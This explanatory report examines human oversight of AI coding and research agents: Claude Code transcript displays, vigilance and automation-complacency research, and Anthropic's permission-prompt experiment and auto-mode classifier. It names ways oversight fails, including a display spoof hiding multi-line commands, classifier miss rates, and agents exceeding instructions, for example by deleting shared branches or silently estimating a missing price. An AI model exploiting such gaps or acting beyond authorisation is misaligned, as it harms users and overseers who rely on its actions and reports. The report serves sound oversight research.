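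Research agents can also list their sources at the end, which is more useful than a count. A parent who sees that the ticket price came from a reseller can check the price on the aquarium's own site. But a list of cited sources normally leaves out pages the agent opened and rejected, and searches that found nothing. In the aquarium example, a failed search for the youth price would be the best evidence of the error.

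### Hidden, available on demand, or never kept

Cherny defended the change by pointing out that the file names were still available, which was true. Sawers reports that one developer wanted the full record without the clutter of verbose mode, and built claude-devtools, a free program that reads the session logs on the user's computer and reconstructs the file reads, searches, edits and sub-agents' work. The developer didn't need Anthropic's cooperation because Claude Code was already saving this information.

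Details shown on demand are available only as long as the log that holds them. Claude Code deletes old conversations after a period that users can set, and Anthropic described several faults in how it keeps these records in its notes for April 2026. One made the program ignore the user's setting in some configurations and delete anything older than 30 days. Another could make the program fail to save part of a transcript when the disk was full, without recording the failure. An investigator who relied on those logs could have found an unexplained gap.

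Thinking summaries differ because Claude Code does not request them by default. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, said that most people did not look at the thinking and that hiding it changed only the interface, not how the model reasons. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), a digest of new features, lists the change under "Other wins". Skipping the summaries makes Claude Code respond faster.

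The description is accurate about the model, but the setting also affects the saved record. *Claude Code Configuration*, a page on a user's personal site, warns that transcripts saved with summaries off do not contain the thinking, which can cause analysis tools to report wrongly that the model has started to think less. A user who turns summaries on after a bad run will get them only for later runs, because Claude Code never generated them for the earlier one. The same page says that Claude Code began hiding summaries in version 2.1.69, which Anthropic released on 5 March. If that is right, users had been without them for almost four weeks before the release notes mentioned the change.

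Some developers had used this text to supervise the agent. One wrote in the Hacker News thread that the model would often identify several things it needed to look up and then not do so, which was a cue to interrupt. Futurism's *Black Box AI* relays a Bloomberg report that developers at workshops in London had also noticed the missing thinking and were worried about accountability. Wu replied that the system was "incredibly secure" and attributed their concern to poor communication. That reply may reassure people about attacks, but it doesn't help a programmer see why the agent chose the staging file.

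A user who sees a count of four files at least knows there are files to ask about, but a display can also hide information without any sign that it is missing. Until version 2.1.113, on 17 April, Claude Code's transcript did not show the full text of a multi-line command if the first line was a comment, which is a note that the computer ignores. A harmless comment could therefore hide lines that did something else. Anthropic classed this as a way to spoof the display and fixed it.

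When Claude Code's automated checks block a tool call, the user can review the call in a list and approve it anyway. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not allowed that approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if that's only because the terminal window is too short.

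## Progress displays and the user who is waiting

Most users inside Anthropic may have preferred Claude Code's shorter display, but people can also enjoy watching a system work when what they see is unrelated to the quality of the result. The best-known demonstration of this predates AI agents and used travel websites.

### Websites that showed their work

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to search for the same trip on a simulated travel site. Some got their results at once. The rest watched a progress bar for 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds, and some of them also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. The list was an animation, and everyone got the same flights at the same prices. People who saw the list rated the service's value at an average of 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only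 the bar. Ratings were higher with the list at every waiting time.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion, in which the appearance of effort raises the value people see in a service. They attribute the effect to gratitude, arguing that people who watch a company apparently working for them feel they owe it something. Relief from uncertainty does not seem to be the cause, since people in a third experiment reported about the same uncertainty with and without the list. The amount of work people believe the site has done does not seem to be the cause either. Participants who read a list of about 100 sites before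 a 30-second wait estimated that the service had searched 53 of them, while those who watched the search estimated 28. The watchers still rated the service higher, at 5.13 against 4.49.

The illusion has a limit, because visible effort can lower ratings when the result is poor. The last experiment tested this on a simulated dating site, where everyone got the same "perfect match" with the same compatibility score, but the photograph varied. After a 15-second wait, visible effort raised the site's rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photograph was attractive and lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when it was unattractive.

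These websites were not AI agents, and anyone could judge the photographs at a glance. An agent's errors are often much harder to see. The $140 that the parents would save on aquarium passes looks equally plausible whether the youth price is real or estimated. If the labor illusion carries over to agents, visible effort would probably make wrong answers of this kind more attractive as well as right ones.

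People can do better work when customers can see them doing it. In the food-service experiments of *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, when customers and staff could see each other, customers reported 22.2% higher quality and service times fell by 19.2%. The staff also felt more appreciated. A progress display has no such effect on an agent, which takes the same steps whether or not the interface shows them.

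### An assistant that reports every five seconds

For language-model agents, the closest equivalent is a study of a voice assistant in a car. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, recruited 45 people from a car company, seated them in a mock-up and had them read requests aloud. One request was for the fastest route to a Mr Bergheim, who had emailed his address, with a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%. The assistant took six steps and 45 seconds to handle this request, and three steps and 26 seconds to handle a simpler one.

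In the silent version, the screen showed "I am planning..." and the assistant said nothing more until its full answer. In the other version, it announced a planned step or a result every five seconds, aloud and on the screen, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took the same amount of time. Every participant tried both, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

| Rating | Average change with updates | 95% confidence interval |
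|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +1.2 | 0.90 to 1.54 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.3 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | −4.4 | −8.5 to −0.4 |

The effect on perceived speed is large, but the effect on trust is small and could be close to zero. Workload fell, mainly because people were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the extra messages to increase it. People's ratings of mental demand did not change significantly.

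Participants also rated the assistant with updates as better at detecting and handling risks, the largest improvement among the user experience ratings. The researchers had scripted both versions to carry out the same tasks with the same success, so the updates made the assistant seem safer without changing what it did.

One update gave the street and town that the assistant had found in Mr Bergheim's email, so a driver who knew he had moved could have objected before the navigation started. But the script contained no such error, so the study cannot show how many drivers would have noticed one. The researchers limit their advice to tasks of up to about a minute, because they expect updates over many minutes to overwhelm people.

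### What one progress message can do

If the parents see the line "Checking ticket prices" unchanged for four minutes when earlier steps took ten seconds, the agent is probably stuck, and they can stop it. Users often lack this information. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), eight participants had trouble following an agent's work, including telling whether a computation was still running. A spinning icon might not have helped them, because an icon that the browser animates by itself keeps turning after the agent has stopped.

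Two seconds after the request, the same line does little more than reassure the parents that something is happening. It can mislead them later if they remember it and assume that every price in the answer came from the aquarium.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested a display that had no connection to the quality of the answer. They had 234 people ask a chatbot for advice about a habit and a difficult feeling. Some first saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds, in which the chatbot promised to rely on expert knowledge. A separate instruction generated that promise, and the instruction that generated the advice was the same for everyone. People who saw the promise gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from people who saw no pane. One participant took the pane as confirmation that the advice rested on reliable sources.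 Ratings of competence did not differ significantly, so the pane did not improve every impression. (A later section covers whether reasoning text persuades people that a particular answer is correct.)

### A test that separates information from reassurance

An informative display and a misleading one can both raise trust ratings, so a better test is whether the display affects people's behaviour differently when the agent is wrong than when it is right. Researchers could run this test like the comparison suggested for Claude Code, with planted errors and one group that sees no display.

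The table gives invented results for a group without a display and for three possible displays. The last column, d′, measures how well people tell wrong runs from correct ones.

| Display | Wrong runs stopped | Correct runs stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Informative | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Reassuring | 19% | 5% | 0.77 |
| Misleading | 15% | 10% | 0.25 |

The informative display helps people stop more of the wrong runs without stopping more of the correct ones. With the reassuring display, people stop fewer runs of both kinds. The two rates fall by different numbers of percentage points, but d′ hardly changes, so the difference is only in how readily people object, as with Anna and Ben. In 100 runs, 20 of them wrong, people using the reassuring display would miss about two more errors and make four fewer needless interruptions. That trade is worthwhile for restaurant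 suggestions but not for bank transfers. The misleading display is worse than showing nothing, because people stop fewer of the wrong runs but no fewer of the correct ones.

The errors in such a test have to be ones that users can't see in the finished result. The dating site experiment doesn't pass, even though visible effort had opposite effects on good and bad results. People recognised the poor result by looking at it, not from the list of hobbies scrolling past, which gave no information about the photograph.

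Feelings about a wait can also change while behaviour stays the same. In *Counting the Wait*, Tan and Nov (2026) interrupted 425 people during a visual puzzle task for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A countdown frustrated people more than a clock showing the time elapsed, but waits felt longer with no time display than with a countdown. None of this made a significant difference to how well people did when the task resumed. They were solving puzzles rather than supervising an agent, so the result may not carry over.

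### What people do in a wait of a minute or two

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a paper from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily at a large technology company. Ten said they often watch the agent for mistakes. Eleven also switch to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Watching sometimes helped, as when one person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the traces unreadable, and watching felt like wasted time. One participant kept missing the moment when the agent finished, despite looking out for it. Another, who said "I basically trust it," had no technical background and could not evaluate the work at all.

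The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. In it, a second language model reads the conversation, the reasoning trace and the emerging code or video. It lists choices the agent made without instructions from the user, such as the formula a potluck app uses to decide how many dishes people should bring. It also suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask it questions, but it cannot act on the agent's work, and only the user can send the agent new instructions.

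Sixteen people worked on one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. They waited for the agent 119 times, typically for about 75 seconds.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
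| Feeling involved in the agent's work (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Mental demand doubled with Sidecar but barely changed in the car. A likely reason is that Sidecar gave people decisions to judge, while the car's updates required no response. Some suggestions also came too quickly or too far ahead of the work. One designer who did not write code had no use for questions about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

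Six participants using Sidecar discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building, realised they wanted something different and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. This is better evidence that the intermediate steps informed people than any rating in the car study, because people acted on what they read.

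The study still falls short of the test. The researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows how many bad decisions participants missed or how often a suggestion made them change something that was fine. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, so they would probably have missed any problem that the second model missed. Five also mentioned the tool's novelty, which would wear off.

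### The case for reassurance

Someone who has left the screen cannot correct the agent, so a display that makes people more willing to wait might help oversight even if its messages contain nothing useful. People stayed on the agent's tab throughout 54% of waits without Sidecar and 89% with it. If they could catch errors only in the waits they stayed for, and were equally good at spotting them in both conditions, they would catch about two thirds more errors with Sidecar.

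That estimate is generous, because a person can keep the tab open while looking at a phone, as one participant did. Sidecar also held people's attention by giving them something to do, and a cheerful status line may not hold it. The best evidence that visible effort alone makes people willing to wait is still Buell and Norton's choice experiment, where the longest wait was a minute.

Reassurance can also encourage people to leave the assistant unattended. In interviews after the car study, participants wanted fewer updates once they trusted the assistant, but still wanted detail when a request was unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky, such as one involving email. Kirmayr and colleagues therefore recommend detailed updates at first and shorter ones once the assistant has proved reliable. They suggest that the software could estimate its own reliability from how often users accept, correct or override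 its work.

This is reasonable when failures are obvious, as when the car stops at the wrong restaurant. When errors are hidden, it becomes circular, because the software would count every error the user missed as a success. A display that made users more accepting would raise the reliability estimate, so the software would show them less, and the next error would be harder to find. Developers who want displays to shrink as agents improve need a measure of reliability independent of the user's approval, such as checking a sample of finished runs against the original sources.

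## Experiments on people who watch automated systems

A display that shrinks as the agent proves reliable works only if users still notice when the agent fails. Psychologists have studied people in that position since the Second World War, first at radar screens and later in cockpits and control rooms. Their experiments mainly concern two of the five conditions: whether the user looks, and whether someone who has only been watching can act in time.

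### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he reported his first results in 1948. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moves around a blank white face like the hand of a clock, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps, it skips a step, and the observer has to report each skip.

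*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how tank crews and similar teams keep watch, describes people who watched for one or two hours. Detections fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement.

Other laboratories found a similar decline from very different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces three of their curves. Detections fall from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. The starting points matter as much as the decline, because even fairly fresh observers missed between 15% and 33% of the signals.

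Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A telephone message one hour into the watch, urging people to try harder, sharply improved performance, although people who were waiting for the call did worse overall. The 2025 history attributes the improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in itself. If that is right, telling users on a help page to monitor their agent will probably do little.

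Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small, and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals like the clock hand produced larger losses, and Teichner assumed that tired eyes explained the difference. He also harshly criticized the research because few experimenters had measured how often a fresh observer would detect the signal, and most gave people too little practice.

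### Why watchers miss more

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main explanations. According to overload theories, close watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. In underload theories, the cause is boredom, which lets the mind wander. Another explanation is that people continually and unconsciously weigh the task against whatever else they could be doing. There is evidence that harder tasks make the decline worse, and also evidence that easier tasks do. In one study, a moderately demanding task prevented the decline, but later studies have not always reproduced that result.

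The explanation that people have better things to do seems to fit users of agents best, since they usually have other work and a phone within reach.

In many experiments, hits and false alarms fall together over time while d′, signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity, hardly changes, so the watchers have only become more reluctant to report a signal. Other experiments found a real loss of sensitivity, and the two results have conflicted since 1963. The 2025 history stresses another possibility, that watchers stop paying attention for a while and so report nothing.

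These causes need different remedies. A reluctant user might object more often if pausing the agent were easy and had no drawbacks, while a user who is looking elsewhere needs an alarm.

People also detect more signals when the signals are frequent, stay visible for longer and appear in a predictable place. They detect fewer when harmless events go by faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. In experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although people still missed many signals. Rest and control over the pace help, while rewards help only briefly.

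The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that laboratories create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to do a dull task they would never choose. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic, but point out that drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events over time. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study in which mammogram readers' sensitivity did not fall, possibly because the stakes were high.

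### Complacency with a consistent machine

Mackworth's observers had no machine to help them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a program that did most of the watching. Complacency here means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working.

Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the program monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the program missed a fault, the participant was supposed to catch it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same design with 24 people in more detail. There were 16 faults every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds if nobody dealt with it.

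| Condition | Faults the program caught, out of 16 | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate ten-minute blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The researchers told everyone that the program was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks. After four blocks, people caught more than 80% of the faults the program missed if its reliability varied, but still caught far fewer if its reliability was constant. In the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes.

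People whose program missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better at catching faults than people whose program missed two. That is surprising, because a program that misses almost half of all faults gives people little reason to trust it. The 1992 report suggests that people form a fixed opinion of a program early if its reliability is constant, but keep revising their opinion if its reliability changes. People whose program varied were more alert, but they steered and managed fuel as well as those whose program was constant, so they had not neglected their other work to watch the gauges.

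For the last 20 minutes, the program stopped catching faults. People who were used to constant reliability improved, but never did as well as the others.

In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people had only the monitoring task, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having something else to do, as someone who has handed a task to an agent normally does.

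### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to understand what is going on. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving the relevant facts and grasping what they imply. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness, using a navigation task and an expert system, which is a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions.

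When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control they kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The researchers concluded that the loss most likely came from the shift from active to passive processing, because watching a decision does not require the mental work of making one.

Automation comes in degrees. An agent may suggest a ticket for the user to buy, choose one and wait for approval, buy it unless the user objects, or buy it and report afterwards. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved. The broadest comparison, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combines 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but lowered situation awareness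 and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

Language-model agents are well past that point, since their main purpose is to select actions. A streaming display shows the user each choice, but the agent still makes it.

Short periods of automation may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes in which a program took over one of their three tasks. They performed about as well after returning to manual control as they had before. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

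### Bainbridge's argument

In industrial plants, operators may go for months without controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves them unprepared for the job that remains:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, partly because they consider people unreliable. Operators keep the rest, including the job of watching the system and taking over when it fails.
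2. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the plant, and both fade without use. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth.
3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to form. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
4. Operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice.
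5. Watching closely cannot solve this, because attention fails within about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.
6. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators are in no position to judge whether those decisions are right.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

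Bainbridge's paper has few measurements of its own, and the fifth step of its argument overstates the evidence. It cites Mackworth's work for the claim that effective attention beyond half an hour is impossible, but Mackworth's observers lost only about 10 percent of their detections in that time. The steps about skill do not depend on that claim and are more worrying, because a half-hour break cannot restore a skill that someone has not used for a year.

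Some of Bainbridge's remedies resemble what agent developers now offer. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is too late. An agent that fills in a missing youth price and carries on hides a problem in the same way. Bainbridge was sceptical of making operators keep a log to hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

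*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and concludes that systems have become faster and more reliable, but the problems described in *Ironies of Automation* remain. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can also make a problem worse.

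### Do these results apply to language-model agents?

No one using an agent stares at a clock hand, and the differences don't all point the same way.

| | Typical experiment | User with an agent | Catching errors is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of an error | A skip or a moving needle | A plausible sentence, number or file name | Harder |
| How long it lasts | Seconds | As long as the software keeps the trace | Easier |
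| Pace | The experimenter sets it | The user can often pause or reread | Easier |
| Other work | None, or tasks the experimenter sets | Whatever the user likes | Harder |

It is hard to say whether an agent's errors count as frequent or rare. Agents fail much more often than the automatic systems in a power station, and people catch frequent signals more easily. But for a person reading a trace, the relevant rate is the share of lines that contain a sign of trouble. If three of the 300 file names in the Claude Code example were wrong, that rate would be one in a hundred, the same as in the clock test.

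A pure vigilance decrement is unlikely during a single wait of 75 seconds, the typical length in the Sidecar study, though it can appear within minutes when the task is very demanding. It is a more realistic danger for a programmer who supervises agents all afternoon. Replay lets the programmer find a wrong price they missed earlier, but that doesn't help if the agent has already sent the email or if the display shows only a tick instead of the price.

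Complacency probably carries over better to users of agents. In the second flight experiment it disappeared when people had no other work, and users of agents nearly always have some. It might even be worse with agents. Participants could see a needle move off centre, so they could tell when the program's performance changed. When an agent's mistakes are hidden in a plausible answer, a user may think its performance is steady even though its reliability varies a great deal from task to task.

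Out-of-the-loop problems should also carry over, but the skill involved is often different. An experienced programmer who lets an agent write all the code may slowly lose the ability to check it. The designer in the Sidecar study who did not write code never had that ability. Writing some code by hand might help the programmer, but the designer needs evidence that a non-programmer can judge, such as a working preview.

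There is little direct evidence on agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, observes that researchers have only begun to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings. In some of the closest results, which later sections cover, people approving an agent's commands refused less often as a session went on, and programmers' scrutiny briefly returned after they saw a failure. To measure a vigilance decrement, researchers could extend the planted-error test suggested for progress displays to a session of an hour or more, give people other work to do, and report the results for each ten-minute period. They should also vary how often the agent fails, because results at a failure rate of 20% may not hold at 1%.

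### Can developers support the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. It argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers can unintentionally make this worse. Tired users approve plans quickly. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes users even less likely to check carefully.

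The paper lists supports for developers to build into their products and for employers to organise. These are the most concrete:

| Support | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Users record their own view before they see the agent's | Adopting the agent's answer as a starting point |
| The software asks at critical moments what assumption an approval rests on | Approving out of habit |
| The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together | Fatigue from many small decisions |
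| The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Failing to notice that oversight has stopped working |
| Auditors compare the agent's summaries with its raw action logs | Trusting an account that differs from what the agent did |
| Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI | Tiredness and loss of skill |

Mackworth's results support the breaks well. Recording a view first is promising because it makes the user think through the decision instead of watching it, a reason similar to the one Endsley and Kiris gave. But it takes time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

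Planted errors are more controversial. They raise the rate of signals, which improves detection in vigilance experiments, and they test whether the reviewer is still checking. Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, arguing that operators would stop trusting it. Airport security has a way to avoid this problem, because screeners can be told immediately that a threatening image was only a test. An agent's software could also reveal the planted error immediately, and remove it before anyone used the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more concerned about surveillance, because an employer could use reviewers' scores to judge their performance.

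Most of these supports depend on having an employer. The parents at the aquarium have nobody to take turns with, so only the changes to the product itself apply to them.

The strongest objection to the paper is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan of many steps. This difference is real, but their other evidence is weaker. They cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people become worse at catching an agent's errors. They also argue that agents change too quickly for people to adapt, which is plausible but also untested.

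In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often than new ones, which fits adaptation somewhat better than it fits a steady loss of attention. No one has yet followed the same people for months and counted the errors they miss. Until then, breaks and batch review are easy to justify because they take little effort, but scoring every reviewer on planted errors would need stronger evidence.

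## Anthropic's test of 1,053 people approving agent commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people answered an agent's permission prompts, and most approved the one that contained a clearly dangerous command. A permission prompt meets three of the five conditions for catching an error, because the command leaves a sign, the sign is on the screen, and the user can stop the action with one click. The experiment therefore tests the other two conditions, whether people read the command and recognise the danger.

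### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so none of the code was theirs. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, Claude Code's automated check.

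The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers refused about 17% of those that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check did equally well at any point.

Fatigue explains at most a small part of this. If everyone had refused at the early rate, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even that decline may not be entirely due to fatigue, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start.

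There is some evidence of a similar decline in real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and reviewers put less effort into comments, while the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to habit under a growing workload.

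### The four possible outcomes

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. People refused 143 in total, so they and the check both caught 143 − 6 = 137, and neither caught the remaining 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
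| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the check and a person, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. Adding the human decisions would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That gain is smaller than the 13.6% figure suggests. If people had refused the commands the check missed at that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, but they refused only 6. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, and there is little sign that people and the check did so here.

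The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with the check running. They might read less carefully if they knew software had already approved a command, or more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code doesn't prompt the user for every action, but it goes back to asking after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

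Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. Many people may approve commands by reflex, as Anthropic infers, but the approval rate alone can't prove it, because most commands are safe and a careful user should approve them.

If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a careful user who refuses those 10 and another 20 that take a poor approach to the task approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but has about a 74% chance of approving all 10 dangerous ones.

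Some people also read the prompt and approve the command without being able to tell what it would do, because the prompt shows the command but not its effect on their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

The 97% figure also leaves out actions that users are no longer asked to approve. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

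Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to say so (61%) as the others (67%). The careful reviewers may assume that checking the code covers the agent's actions, but a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

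### The limits of the experiment

The testers were paid to complete tasks in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to protect, so they had little reason to refuse a command. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depended partly on the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. The experiment therefore probably understates how often people would protect their own databases. High stakes don't guarantee care, though. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

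The 143 refusals may have come from about one tester in seven reading every prompt, or from everyone reading about one prompt in seven. The test also can't distinguish between these explanations, because each person received only one planted command. Employers could choose consistently careful people as reviewers if such people exist, but if everyone is careful now and then, reducing the number of prompts would probably help more.

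A larger gap in the published results is that Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Without it, nobody can calculate their sensitivity, d′. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands early in a session and 0.5% later, d′ would be 0.93 both times, and they would only have become more reluctant to refuse. If they still refused 3% later, d′ would have fallen to 0.24, a serious loss of sensitivity.

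Anthropic published the results while making auto mode the default, and it had commercial reasons to want that change. Its announcement says that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the kind the check handles best. But the gap is so large that if people working on real projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the participants did, they would still catch only 41%, less than half the check's rate.

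Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the test's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the difference may come partly from who uses each mode and for what.

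Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The check's reliability matters more now that it makes most of these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), since version 2.1.283 terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

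According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the check lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further review. A second model evaluates most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

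In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) may want to delete only the copies on their own computer. If the agent also deletes the shared copies, the model could mistake the request for consent because the two are related.

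*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a test built from cases like this. Its 128 requests have a clear purpose but leave open which items the agent may change, how much damage it could do or how risky the action is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the check missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

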